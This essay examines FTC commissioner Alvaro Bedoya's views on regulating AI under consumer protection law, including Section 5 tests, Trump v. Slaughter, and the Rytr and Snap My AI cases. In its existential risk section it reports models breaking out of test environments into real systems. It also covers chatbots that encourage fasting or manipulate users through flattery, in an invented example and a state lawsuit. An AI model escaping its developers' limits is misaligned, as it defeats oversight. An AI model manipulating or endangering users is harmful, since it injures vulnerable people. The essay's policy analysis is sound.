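# Alvaro Bedoya on generative AI, surveillance and consumer protection

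## Bedoya's career and the FTC's powers

Alvaro Bedoya is an American privacy lawyer who served from May 2022 to June 2025 as a commissioner of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces consumer protection and competition law. While he was there, generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video on request, became a mass-market product. Bedoya argued, most fully in an April 2023 speech, that existing consumer protection and civil rights law already applied to AI, and that surveillance, deception and other present harms should come first. Many politicians assumed instead that the law had not kept up with AI. Some prominent people in the field were warning of existential risk, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe, and Bedoya had little patience with that emphasis.

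Much of that argument rests on a few general words in the FTC Act of 1914. This section explains how the agency works and how Bedoya joined it.

### From the Senate to the commission

Bedoya was born in Lima, Peru, in 1982 and grew up in Vestal, New York. He studied at Harvard and Yale Law School, spent two years at the law firm WilmerHale, and then went to work for Senator Al Franken, a Minnesota Democrat. He became chief counsel of a new Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, which Franken chaired. Smartphones had begun to transmit their owners' locations, and Franken introduced a bill that would have required companies to get permission before collecting or sharing that information. The bill never became law. Bedoya also worked on facial recognition, and Franken questioned the FBI and Facebook at a 2012 hearing on the subject.

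In 2014 Bedoya founded the Center on Privacy and Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University's law school, and became its first director. The center studies who is most burdened by surveillance, with particular attention to race and class. Its first Color of Surveillance conference, in 2016, covered government monitoring of African Americans, and later ones covered the surveillance of immigrants, religious minorities, and poor and working people. The center became known for its reports on police use of face recognition. Bedoya also worked on corporate practices, pressing Google to stop carrying advertisements for payday loans, which it agreed to do in 2016.

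President Joe Biden nominated Bedoya to the FTC in September 2021, for the seat Rohit Chopra was leaving. Lina Khan, the agency's new chair, welcomed his knowledge of surveillance and data security. Republicans on the Senate Commerce Committee objected mainly to Twitter posts in which he had strongly attacked Donald Trump and the immigration enforcement agency ICE. They argued that someone so partisan did not belong on a bipartisan commission.

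The committee tied in December 2021 and again in March 2022, so the full Senate had to vote to pull the nomination out of committee. On May 11, 2022, the Senate confirmed him 51 to 50, with Vice President Kamala Harris breaking the tie. The commission had been split between two Democrats and two Republicans since Chopra's departure, and Bedoya's arrival gave Khan a majority. His term was due to end in September 2026.

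### How the FTC works

Five commissioners head the FTC. The president nominates them, the Senate confirms them, and they serve staggered seven-year terms. No more than three may belong to the same party. The president chooses one of the commissioners as chair.

*Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court ruling that ended the commissioners' protection from dismissal, lists the agency's powers. The FTC administers about 80 statutes. It writes rules that carry the force of law, investigates businesses, hears cases in-house, and sues in federal court, where it can seek injunctions, refunds and civil penalties. In September 2025 it obtained a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon under a law on online subscriptions.

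A typical case begins with an investigation by the agency's staff. If they recommend action, the commissioners vote on a complaint, which sets out what the company allegedly did and which law it allegedly broke. The commissioners need only have "reason to believe" that a violation has occurred, so a complaint is just an accusation. The agency can then take the case to a federal court or to one of its own administrative law judges. The commissioners can review an administrative law judge's decision before a court of appeals hears any challenge.

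Most companies settle instead by accepting a consent order, which binds them to certain terms, often for twenty years, and usually involves no admission of liability. A company that later violates the order faces civil penalties, whereas a first violation of the FTC Act's general ban on unfair or deceptive practices usually carries none. Because no court rules on whether the FTC read the law correctly, a consent order is good evidence of what the commissioners at the time thought the law allowed, but much weaker evidence of how a judge would rule.

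Commissioners can also publish statements with their votes to agree, dissent or explain, and colleagues can join them. These statements have no legal force, but they are the best guide to what a commissioner believed, because a commissioner may vote for a settlement with a good result while doubting part of the reasoning behind it. Bedoya's record includes statements he wrote, statements by others that he joined, and cases he voted for without either.

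### Deception and unfairness

The ban itself sits in Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices as well as unfair methods of competition. The Act does not define deception. The commission did so in a policy statement of 1983, which courts have largely followed, and the test has three elements:

- **A misleading claim, omission or practice.** It must be likely to mislead. Nobody need have fallen for it yet, and the company need not have intended to deceive.
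- **A reasonable consumer.** The question is how consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances would understand the company. If it aims its message at a particular group, such as children or the seriously ill, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would take it.
- **Materiality.** The point must matter to consumers' choices, for example about whether to buy a product or how to use it.

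Snapchat is a simple example. The company told users that photos and videos sent through its app would disappear within seconds, but the FTC alleged in a 2014 complaint that recipients had several easy ways to keep them. The claim was therefore misleading, an ordinary user had no reason to doubt it, and it was material because disappearing messages were the reason to choose the app. Snapchat settled the case.

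Unfairness needs no false claim at all. A company can say nothing, or tell the truth, and still treat people unfairly. Congress wrote the modern test into the statute in 1994, after years of complaint that the FTC had used the word too freely:

- **Substantial injury.** The practice must cause it or be likely to cause it. A small loss for each of a great many people can be enough. Lost money and damage to health are the standard cases, and under the commission's own policy statement of 1980 emotional distress alone usually falls short.
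- **No reasonable way to avoid it.** Consumers who could have seen the harm coming and gone elsewhere do not qualify.
- **No outweighing benefit.** The commission must weigh the injury against what the practice does for consumers or for competition.

In 2012 the FTC applied this test to DesignerWare, whose software let rent-to-own shops record keystrokes, capture screenshots and switch on the webcams of laptops in customers' homes. The agency alleged that this exposed renters' passwords, medical details and private lives. Renters could not avoid the harm because the software was hidden, and helping shops recover computers did not justify it. That case also ended in a consent order.

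Neither test mentions any technology, which is the strongest point in favor of Bedoya's view that the law needed no rewriting to reach AI. But the tests leave open how likely a future injury must be, and whether a loss of privacy is a "substantial injury" when no money goes missing. Under the 1994 text, the commission may treat established public policy as evidence of unfairness, but not as the main basis for finding it. A commissioner who thinks an algorithm is unjust still has to identify an injury and show that consumers could not have avoided it.

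### Dismissal and *Trump v. Slaughter*

President Trump fired Bedoya and Rebecca Slaughter, the only other Democrat on the commission, on March 18, 2025. The FTC Act allowed a president to remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Trump alleged none of these. The dismissal letters, quoted in NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump's Power Over Independent Agencies*, said their continued service was "inconsistent with my administration's priorities".

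Bedoya called the dismissal illegal and wrote on X that the president wanted the agency to be "a lapdog for his golfing buddies". He and Slaughter sued nine days later. On June 9 he formally resigned. NOTUS reported that he had left the lawsuit to look for other work. He then joined the American Economic Liberties Project, an advocacy group opposed to concentrated corporate power. The district court dismissed his claims as moot, so no court ruled on his own removal.

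Slaughter continued the lawsuit alone. She won in the district court in July 2025, but in September the Supreme Court let her dismissal stand while it considered the case. Justice Elena Kagan warned in a dissent that the president might now "extinguish the agencies' bipartisanship and independence", as quoted in the BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*. On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled six to three against Slaughter.

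Chief Justice John Roberts started from the Constitution's text, which gives "the executive Power" to a single president. He reasoned that no president can carry out the laws alone, so others must help, and that they answer to the president only if the president can fire them. He found support in the First Congress, which debated the removal of department heads in 1789. On his reading, it concluded that the removal power belonged to the president and that Congress could not limit it.

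The obstacle was *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), in which a unanimous Court had upheld the same clause protecting FTC commissioners, on the ground that the agency exercised no executive power. Roberts answered that an agency obviously exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies in the government's name, and the Court overruled the old decision. He also doubted that independence takes the politics out of an agency. He argued that commissioners who are free of the president tend to become more beholden to Congress, and that voters can no longer tell whom to blame.

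Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for herself, Kagan and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought *Humphrey's* should have decided the case. She pointed out that the Constitution mentions removal only in connection with impeachment, and that Congress and presidents of both parties had been setting up commissions with this kind of protection since 1887. The FTC had also changed less than the majority supposed, since it could already investigate, make rules and bring enforcement actions in 1935. Congress had wanted expert bodies that a president could not easily turn against enemies or use to reward friends. The other safeguards depend on removal protection, because a president who can fire commissioners at will can get around the party limit by dismissing everyone from the opposing side.

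Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with Roberts but shared some of the dissent's unease. He wrote that Congress might not have given the FTC such broad authority over "unfair or deceptive" practices had it known that presidents would one day control the agency. He imagined a business out of favor with the White House that survives an investigation by one agency, only for an FTC rule to outlaw one of its longstanding practices. He proposed that the courts take back some of the power Congress had delegated, which would narrow the FTC's authority under Section 5 regardless of its commissioners' politics.

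The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Roberts's case is about who should answer to the voters, and the FTC's later conduct cannot refute it. Sotomayor was right on the narrower question of whether the party limit still serves its purpose. The limit caps one party at three seats but does not require a president to fill the other two. The commission had only two members when the Court ruled. In November 2026 Trump nominated Chris Mufarrige, the head of the agency's consumer protection work. Godoy (2026) reported in *Trump's latest FTC commissioner pick faces senate hearing* that he would be the third Republican. That would fill the party's quota and leave no Democrat to write a dissent.

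Congress could restore some of the partisan balance. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests minimum attendance rules, or a supermajority requirement that would make at least one minority-party vote necessary. Either change would slow the agency, and a president could veto the bill.

The ruling directly affects AI because the sitting commissioners decide how to read Section 5, at least until a court disagrees. *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter* (Branch, 2026) reports that within days of the ruling, the FTC issued a policy statement asserting that Section 5 could override certain state AI laws, while acknowledging that the Act does not expressly say so.

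## The 2023 speech on generative AI and his view of AI risk

Bedoya gave his fullest account of AI in April 2023, in a keynote called "Early Thoughts on Generative AI" at the Washington summit of the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). ChatGPT had been released four months earlier. Italy's data protection authority had just banned it, and Canada's privacy commissioner announced an investigation on the first morning of the conference. Both regulators could rely on general privacy laws, which the United States did not have. Bedoya argued that American regulators could start work without such a law.

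Facciponti (2023), in *Notes from IAPP's Global Privacy Summit 2023*, reported that Bedoya associated generative AI with "awe and wonder" as well as risk. He criticized what he called a "powerful myth" that AI is unregulated, which he thought helped the few companies with no interest in complying. MLex's *AI sets the global privacy agenda* (2023) quotes him comparing the myth to an older excuse, "We're not a taxi company; we're a tech company", which usually came before a claim that local rules could not possibly apply.

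### The laws that already applied

Bedoya began with Section 5, which he said covers companies "making, selling or using AI", as Duball reported in *IAPP GPS 2023* (2023). A company can deceive people about AI, for example by exaggerating what its product does, or with AI, for example by generating a video of a doctor who does not exist. He added that a company is liable if its AI injures consumers in a way that meets the unfairness test, in a passage that *IAPP or “AI”-PP?* (Feuer, 2023) quotes at length.

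In September 2026, Andrew Ferguson, the Republican who now chairs the FTC, took much the same position as Bedoya on autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Ferguson holds companies responsible under existing law for what their agents do, Zweifel-Keegan reported in the IAPP column *A view from DC*. Ferguson's agreement carries some weight because he had dissented two years earlier when the commission acted against the writing tool Rytr.

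A law general enough to cover any new technology also gives the agency's leaders wide discretion. In 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) objected on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". The deception test limits the FTC's discretion to some extent, but commissioners of different parties will disagree about whether a chatbot's answer on politics or history is misleading, and Bedoya's reading of Section 5 does little to settle such disagreements.

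He then pointed to laws beyond the FTC Act. The law firm Perkins Coie (2023) lists the civil rights statutes he named: Title VII of the Civil Rights Act (which covers employment), the Fair Housing Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. He also named tort and product liability law, under which injured people can sue for themselves. None of these laws has an exception for software, so a landlord may not use a program to turn away Black tenants.

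But someone has to notice a violation before the law can be enforced. A job applicant rejected by a résumé filter usually gets a form email and cannot compare her treatment with anyone else's. The FTC can't do much for her under Title VII or the Fair Housing Act, because other agencies enforce those laws. Courts also disagree about whether software is a "product" under product liability law.

Bedoya thought Section 5 could fill some of these gaps. In his *Prepared Remarks of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya* (2022), a speech at an advertising industry conference, he argued that discrimination can itself be an unfair practice. Critics had objected that Section 5 never mentions discrimination. He replied that it never mentions privacy or data security either, because Congress defined unfairness by the kind of harm, not by subject.

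That reply answers the objection he quoted, but there is a stronger one. Congress has written detailed discrimination statutes, with named protected groups and specific defenses, and it would be odd if a general word in another law made that detail unnecessary. In September 2023 a federal court in Texas rejected a similar claim by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau that discrimination counts as unfairness under a nearly identical test. The ruling does not bind the FTC, but it makes a discrimination case under Section 5 risky.

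### What ordinary people understand

Bedoya complained that technical experts kept giving a "very dry response" to "breathless pieces" in the press about generative AI. He seems to have shared much of the experts' view. Moens and Selby (2023), in *GPS 2023*, report that he described the output of these systems as mimicry of human thought and creativity. But he considered the dispute irrelevant, because the law depends on "how regular people see it, understand it and feel it".

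The deception test is based on how a reasonable consumer would understand a product, so a company that sells a chatbot as a friend cannot defend itself by saying that any engineer would have known better. Bedoya therefore told developers to "think twice" before releasing a product that leads people to believe it is human.

This is only half right as a summary of the law. An ordinary person's understanding determines what a claim means, but experts usually have to establish whether it is true. Anyone can understand an advertisement saying that a chatbot relieves anxiety, but finding out whether it does takes a clinical trial. Experts matter even more under the unfairness test, where the FTC has to show an injury and connect it to the product.

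The standard also changes as people become familiar with the technology. In early 2023, most people had never used a chatbot and could easily make the mistake of believing that a fluent one understood them. That belief may look less reasonable after years of daily use, and a company can then argue that a plain notice on the screen was enough.

### The black-box defense

Companies sometimes say that nobody, including them, can explain why a model produced a given result. Bedoya warned that the commission "has historically not responded well" to this argument. He urged companies that use AI for "important eligibility decisions", such as who gets a loan, to consider whether they can explain the product and predict its risks. Some statutes effectively require companies to be able to explain their decisions. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must give a rejected applicant the main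 reasons for the rejection, which is difficult if the lender can't explain its model's decision.

Bedoya said the FTC goes after companies that fail to take reasonable measures against reasonably foreseeable risks. That standard is in tension with his remark that even experts cannot look inside a large language model to see how it works. He gave the example of models that can play chess although nobody set out to teach them. If developers did not foresee that ability, it is hard to see how they could have foreseen every injury.

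The statute's unfairness test does not require a company to have foreseen any harm, and an injury that has already happened can be enough. A company can also know that a system it cannot test will fail somehow, without knowing how. A hospital that lets such a system decide which patients to send home has made a choice, because it could have used a simpler program or a doctor.

The answer is weaker when a general-purpose model fails in a rare and novel way, because nobody has settled what "reasonable measures" against such a failure would be. Bedoya was also describing how commissioners had reacted to the excuse, not how courts had ruled on it.

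Outside consumer law, the black box can be a good defense. Zweifel-Keegan reported that Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told a Senate subcommittee in 2026 that hacking laws do not extend neatly to AI agents. The main federal statute applies to someone who "intentionally" gains access to a computer, so if an agent breaks in and no person intended it, prosecutors may have nobody to charge.

### An invented example: the chatbot counselor

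The following case is invented. A company sells teenagers a chatbot for $12 a month and advertises it as "a counselor who gets you, any time of night". The product is a general-purpose language model instructed to sound warm. The company has never tested how it responds to teenagers in distress, and calls it entertainment in the terms of service.

Deception is easy to prove here. The advertisement is aimed at teenagers, so the FTC would consider how a reasonable fifteen-year-old reads it. To her, "counselor" implies some training and some ability to help in a crisis, and the product has neither. The line in the terms of service won't protect the company, because hardly any teenager will see it. The claim is material because counseling is what she is paying for. The FTC could bring this case before anyone was harmed.

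Now suppose the company changes its advertisement to "an AI to chat with, not a counselor" and repeats this on the screen at the start of every conversation. Most of the deception case disappears, although the model is exactly the same. Suppose also that the chatbot has encouraged several users with eating disorders to keep fasting, and that two of them have ended up in hospital. The FTC would have to turn to unfairness:

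- **Injury.** Damage to health counts, whereas a few weeks of misery probably would not. The company will say that these users were already ill, so the FTC needs medical evidence that the chatbot made them worse.
- **Avoidability.** A sick teenager cannot tell in advance which conversation will go wrong. The company will point to the parents, who could have canceled, but they could not see the conversations.
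- **Benefits.** The company will produce lonely teenagers who felt better for having someone to talk to. This helps it less than it might seem. The practice at issue is selling the chatbot without a safeguard for users in crisis, and if a cheap safeguard would have kept the benefits, leaving it out did nobody any good.

The FTC would probably win against the first advertisement. The case against the second would depend almost entirely on the medical evidence, and Bedoya knew such evidence can be messy. In his 2022 speech, he cited research linking prolonged social media use to depression and self-harm among teenagers, but he also called that research nuanced and said social media does not always hurt the average teenager. He wanted the agency to explore hiring child psychologists, an idea he credited to House Republicans.

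A real dispute now resembles this one. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, they mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, particularly to parents. The states also cite the flattery and imitation of human emotion in some of its models as evidence that the company manipulates users and makes them dependent. The states, too, have led with deception, though these are still allegations.

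### Whether existing law is enough

Although Bedoya said in the 2023 speech that existing law applies to AI, he did not claim that it was adequate. "Do I support stronger statutory protections?" he asked, and answered "Absolutely." Ferguson also believes that existing law applies to AI, but he thinks new legislation should wait until that law has proved insufficient.

Bedoya's record before the speech supports that answer. In August 2022 he voted with Lina Khan and Rebecca Slaughter to begin work on a rule about commercial surveillance, roughly the collection, analysis and sale of consumers' data. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Commercial Surveillance and Data Security* was an early notice requesting comment on whether the agency should write new rules. In his column that month, Zweifel-Keegan counted nearly a hundred questions in it.

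Critics called the notice too broad. Bedoya replied that privacy has always concerned the use of information as well as its collection. He cited a nineteenth-century case in which a woman successfully sued a photographer who had taken her portrait at her request and then sold it as a Christmas card. His modern examples included exam software that fails to recognize Black candidates' faces and housing advertisements that certain groups never see, neither of which is mainly a problem of collecting data without permission.

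He would still have preferred a statute. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA) would have set national limits on what companies do with personal data, including a ban on using it to discriminate. Free Press' *FTC Announces Plans to Begin Important Privacy Rulemaking* noted that the bill had cleared a House committee 53 to 2 in July 2022. Bedoya saw no reason for Congress to wait for the FTC. He promised that if the bill passed, he would "not vote for any rule that overlaps with it," as quoted by ITIF (2022), a technology policy think tank.

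The two Republican commissioners voted against the rulemaking. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2022), Noah Phillips thought it exceeded the agency's authority, and Christine Wilson feared that opponents of the ADPPA would use it as an excuse to kill the bill. Bedoya's promise was a fair answer to Wilson, at least for his own vote, but it did not meet Phillips's objection, because offering to give up a power later does not show that the agency has it.

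Neither route succeeded. The bill expired in January 2023 without a vote of the full House. *The FTC's Privacy Rulemaking*, from another law firm, Kelley Drye, predicted that no rule would come soon because the FTC had to use an unusually slow procedure, and the agency never formally proposed one while Bedoya was there. When he gave his keynote, the bill was dead and a rule was still a distant prospect, which probably helps explain why he relied so heavily on existing statutes.

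### Existential risk

Bedoya said that nobody needed "extreme views" to see "new and substantial risks" in generative AI. But he did not see the technology posing "existential threats to our society", according to Facciponti. Perkins Coie also reported the remark, but both accounts quote only a few words of it, so it is hard to tell whether he thought such threats were impossible, remote or just absent from the chatbots of the time.

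He was much clearer about what did worry him, including the effect of chatbots on mental health, especially that of children and teenagers. He also worried about automated decisions on parole, jobs, housing, loans and hospital care, which he called "the decisions that concern me the most". Many of the systems that make such decisions are older than generative AI.

This order of priorities was sensible for an FTC commissioner. People were already losing jobs and homes because of bad software, and the agency had tools that could help them but no obvious tools against extinction. These reasons concern what the FTC can do, though, and we can infer little from them about how large the risk of extinction is.

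The case for worrying about extinction rests on the size of the loss. Fortune (2026) quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. This is a personal estimate, and there is no agreed way to check it. But even if it is a hundred times too high, a 0.1 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, far more than any faulty hiring program could cause. However, one can attach a small probability to almost any disaster, so the argument needs some evidence that the danger is real.

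There is more such evidence now than in 2023. PBS reported that in summer 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the risk of extinction. In *AISN #81*, the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) described a surge of public attention, which the heads of AI companies increased by calling for a slowdown themselves. The break-ins are a long way from extinction, but they show models acting outside the limits their developers had set, which the chatbots of April 2023 had little opportunity to do.

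Bedoya does not appear to have commented publicly on existential risk since the speech. His remark is therefore about the technology of April 2023, and it would be unfair to treat it as his opinion of 2026 models.

Consumer law is poorly suited to this kind of danger. Most victims would be bystanders who never bought anything, and refunds would not help after a catastrophe. The FTC can seek an injunction beforehand, but only against a practice that causes injury or is "likely" to. In a 2016 case against LabMD, a medical laboratory with poor data security, the commissioners said a low probability could be enough if the potential injury was large. A federal appeals court doubted this when it paused their order, reasoning that "likely" cannot include things that are unlikely. It later threw out the order on other grounds. If the court's reading of "likely" is right, a 0.1 percent chance of extinction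 falls outside the unfairness test.

Some campaigners are trying consumer law anyway. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens a case by four nonprofits against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. The nonprofits rely on a California statute about as general as Section 5 and want the court to block the companies' development of AI models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026). California requires private plaintiffs under this law to have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge, which is hard to prove for a catastrophe that has not happened.

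Bedoya wanted developers to work with regulators and civil society groups, and said that the public sector should take part in "stress testing" AI models. This would be useful whichever risk one cares about more, because outside testers could look for harm to depressed teenagers and for attempts by the model to escape a test environment in the same exercise. Section 5 does not require a company to allow outside testing before it releases a model, so making such tests compulsory would probably take a new law of the kind Bedoya had failed to get on privacy.

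## Fake reviews and chatbots: when is an AI company liable?

Bedoya said in 2023 that Section 5 covers companies that make, sell or use AI. It clearly applies to a company that lies about its own product. Two harder cases split the commission along party lines while he was there. One involved a company that sold a writing tool its customers could use to deceive other people, and the other involved a company whose chatbot allegedly put young users at risk.

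### Operation AI Comply

In September 2024 the FTC announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. Four concerned false advertising. DoNotPay had sold an "AI lawyer" that it claimed could replace a human one, and three other businesses had promised customers an income from online shops that AI would help them run. The alleged losses in one of these cases, against FBA Machine, were more than $15 million (DiResta, 2026, *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*).

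Kelley Drye's *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position* called these four cases fairly straightforward, and every commissioner voted for them. The AI hardly mattered to the legal analysis, because a company that promises a lawyer and delivers something much worse has misled its customers.

The fifth case, against the writing tool Rytr, passed by three votes to two, with both Republicans opposed.

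### The case against Rytr

Rytr sells a writing assistant with 43 templates for things like emails, blog posts and song lyrics. In April 2021 it added one called "Testimonial & Review". A user typed a product name or some keywords, chose a tone, and received up to three drafts. Users who paid $29 a month could generate unlimited drafts.

The FTC's main theory was means and instrumentalities, the doctrine that a firm can break Section 5 by giving others the tools to deceive. It goes back to a 1922 Supreme Court case about a clothing company, Winsted Hosiery, that falsely labeled its goods as wool. The shopkeepers who bought them knew the labels were false, so the company said it had deceived nobody. The Court held it responsible anyway, because it had given the shopkeepers a means of defrauding the public. Against Rytr, the argument went like this:

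1. Rytr's drafts contained specific details, often important ones, that had nothing to do with what the user had typed in.
2. A user who copied such a draft and posted it would almost certainly be posting a false review.
3. Shoppers rely on reviews, so the false ones would deceive them.
4. The tool had little or no legitimate use.
5. Rytr was therefore supplying its subscribers with the means to deceive.

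The FTC also alleged unfairness, on these grounds:

1. Rytr offered a service meant to produce unlimited reviews quickly, and what it produced was false.
2. This was likely to flood the market with fake reviews, which mislead shoppers and take sales from honest businesses.
3. Shoppers could not reasonably protect themselves, since a convincing fake looks like a real review.
4. There was no real benefit to weigh against the injury, because the tool had little or no legitimate use.

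Both theories depend heavily on the claim about legitimate use. If honest people also used the tool, the FTC had to weigh how they benefited and probably also had to show that Rytr had some knowledge of the fraud.

Rytr, which had already dropped the feature, settled. The consent order barred it for twenty years from selling any service dedicated to or promoted for generating reviews. The FTC approved the final order in December 2024, again by three votes to two, with Bedoya in the majority. We can't tell from his vote which of the two theories convinced him, or whether both did.

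### What Ferguson and Holyoak objected to

Andrew Ferguson took on the means-and-instrumentalities theory and Melissa Holyoak, the other Republican, took on unfairness. Each joined the other's dissent.

The *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) notes that the FTC had not identified any published review written with Rytr. Ferguson thought the tool had an obvious honest use, because reviews are hard to write well and it gave people a first draft to correct. He agreed that a company may not sell a product whose only reasonable use is deception. But he argued that if a product also has honest uses, the seller is liable only if it knows or has reason to know that the customer will use it to deceive, since otherwise the FTC could pursue the makers of pencils and word processors.

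Ferguson supported his argument with copyright law. In 1984 the Supreme Court refused to hold Sony liable for selling video recorders just because people could use them to copy broadcasts illegally. In 2005 it ruled against Grokster, whose file-sharing software also had legal uses, because the company had distributed it to promote piracy. Ferguson added that generative AI was too young for aggressive regulation, and that banning a tool that helps people write raises First Amendment problems.

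Holyoak's dissent appears in the Federal Register's *Rytr LLC; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024). She argued that the FTC had assumed users would post the drafts without reading them, although Rytr offered three versions to compare. Even an inaccurate draft could help an honest reviewer. Someone writing about a dog shampoo might see a line about shedding, remember that their own dog had started to shed more, and correct the draft to say so. She also thought the ban went too far because it took the tool away from honest users as well.

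The comparison with pencils is poor because a pencil does not invent details, such as how a shampoo affected someone's dog. The order also left Rytr free to sell its general writing assistant, so the majority was not treating every writing tool as illegal. A draft full of invented experiences is much more useful to a dishonest seller than to an honest customer, who has to remove most of them.

The usage figures also look bad for Rytr. According to the complaint, 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 draft reviews, 114 more than 1,000, and 630 more than 100. Even a subscriber who generated three versions of each review, starting the day the feature launched, would need to write more than two reviews a day for over three years to reach 10,000 drafts. Holyoak conceded in a footnote that some of the heavy users' drafts seemed likely to be fake if anyone used them.

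But those figures imply at least 380,000 drafts, and the FTC did not trace any of them to a published review. It didn't strictly have to, since the law covers injuries that are only "likely". Still, a published fake was the obvious thing to look for, and without one the FTC was only inferring injury to shoppers. A few hundred heavy users are also weak evidence of how everyone else used the feature. The dissenters were right that the FTC had not shown that the tool lacked honest uses.

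The FTC would have had a stronger case if it had made the narrower allegation that Rytr's own records gave it reason to know what its heaviest users were doing. That would have fitted the test Ferguson first proposed, though near the end of his argument he asked for proof that the company "knew" it was taking part in someone else's deception. The difference matters because a company can avoid actual knowledge by never looking at its records.

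### The order set aside

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". On December 22, 2025, the commission's only members, Ferguson and a newer Republican, Mark Meador, voted 2-0 to set the Rytr order aside. It was the first FTC action to carry out the plan, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. In the FTC's announcement, Christopher Mufarrige, the agency's head of consumer protection, objected to condemning a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner".

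The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* describes three situations in which a supplier can be liable for its customers' deception:

- The supplier provides deceptive marketing material, which a seller then uses on consumers.
- The product is deceptive in itself, such as a mislabeled work of art.
- The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to break the law. In a 1963 case, the Waltham Watch Company had licensed its famous name to a clock seller, knew that the seller was using it to mislead buyers, and did nothing.

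The commissioners decided that Rytr fitted none of these. They accepted that the allegation about heavy users came closest to showing knowledge, but the FTC had never alleged that Rytr knew or should have known what those users did with the drafts. They rejected the unfairness theory for much the same reasons as Holyoak. They concluded that if Rytr had broken no law, the order protected nobody and only held back innovation.

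This reasoning is careful, but it has no more judicial authority than the original order, because no court has ruled on either. Rytr agreed to the cancellation, so nobody argued the other side, and Ferguson was in effect reviewing his own dissent. The 2025 order also accepts "reason to know" as enough for liability, which would let the current FTC act against a toolmaker that ignores obvious signs of fraud.

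The FTC is still acting against fake reviews themselves. In the same month, it warned companies about possible violations of its new Consumer Review Rule (Mondaq, 2025). Pursuing the businesses behind the reviews avoids affecting people who use the same AI tools honestly. This approach works less well when the seller is anonymous or overseas, because the toolmaker may then be the only company the FTC can reach.

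### The impersonation rule

The FTC had already faced this problem when it wrote a rule against scammers who pose as government agencies or businesses. In 2022 it proposed that the rule also cover anyone who supplied the means for such a scam. Many commenters warned that this would make companies liable for the actions of customers they had no reason to suspect. As Ferguson recounted in his Rytr dissent, the commission dropped the provision and adopted the rest of the rule in early 2024.

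The FTC then proposed a narrower version, under which a company would break the rule by providing goods or services that it "knew or had reason to know" would be used for impersonation. The agency also proposed extending the rule to scammers who impersonate private individuals, partly in response to AI deepfakes.

Suppose a customer of a voice-cloning company uploads recordings of a bank's telephone line and generates hundreds of messages asking people for their passcodes. If the bank complains and the company keeps the account open, the company has reason to know that the customer is impersonating the bank. It would have no such reason to know of misuse if a podcaster cloned her own voice and a thief later stole the file.

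Ferguson used this history against the majority in the best part of his dissent. About six months before the Rytr complaint, the commission had proposed a knowledge requirement for companies whose tools scammers use. The majority could answer that no such requirement applies to a tool without honest uses, but it had not proved that Rytr's tool had none.

The proposal was still pending in September 2024, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted it since. The rule therefore seems to cover the scammers but not the companies whose tools they use, though the FTC could still try to hold those companies liable under Section 5 itself.

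### Snap and My AI

A chatbot raises a different problem, because the company runs the product itself and there may be no dishonest customer to blame. In 2023, Snap gave Snapchat a chatbot called My AI, which used OpenAI's technology and could suggest a recipe or help plan a trip. On January 16, 2025, four days before Trump's inauguration, the FTC announced that it had referred a complaint about My AI to the Justice Department.

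The complaint has never become public. The FTC's *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission In the Matter of Snap, Inc* (2025) is less than a page long. It mentions "risks and harms to young users" and explains that the investigation began with a check on whether Snap was obeying its 2014 settlement over disappearing messages. It does not describe what the chatbot did to anyone or specify whether the FTC was alleging deception, unfairness or both.

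The commission voted 3-0 to publish the statement, and the FTC recorded Ferguson and Holyoak as absent. According to MediaPost's *Snap's My AI Poses Risk To Young Users, FTC Alleges*, the three Democrats, including Bedoya, also voted for the referral itself. Because the complaint is secret, there is no way to know whether Bedoya's vote for the referral had anything to do with his 2023 warning about products that seem human.

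Ferguson did not attend the closed meeting, which he called "farcical". In his *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), he wrote that the complaint was based on a misreading of Section 5 and was "in direct conflict with the guarantees of the First Amendment". He promised a fuller explanation if the Justice Department filed the complaint. Snap also raised the First Amendment. It told the Los Angeles Times, in *FTC refers Snap complaint alleging its chatbot harms young users*, that the complaint ignored its safety work, contained inaccuracies and failed "to identify any tangible harm".

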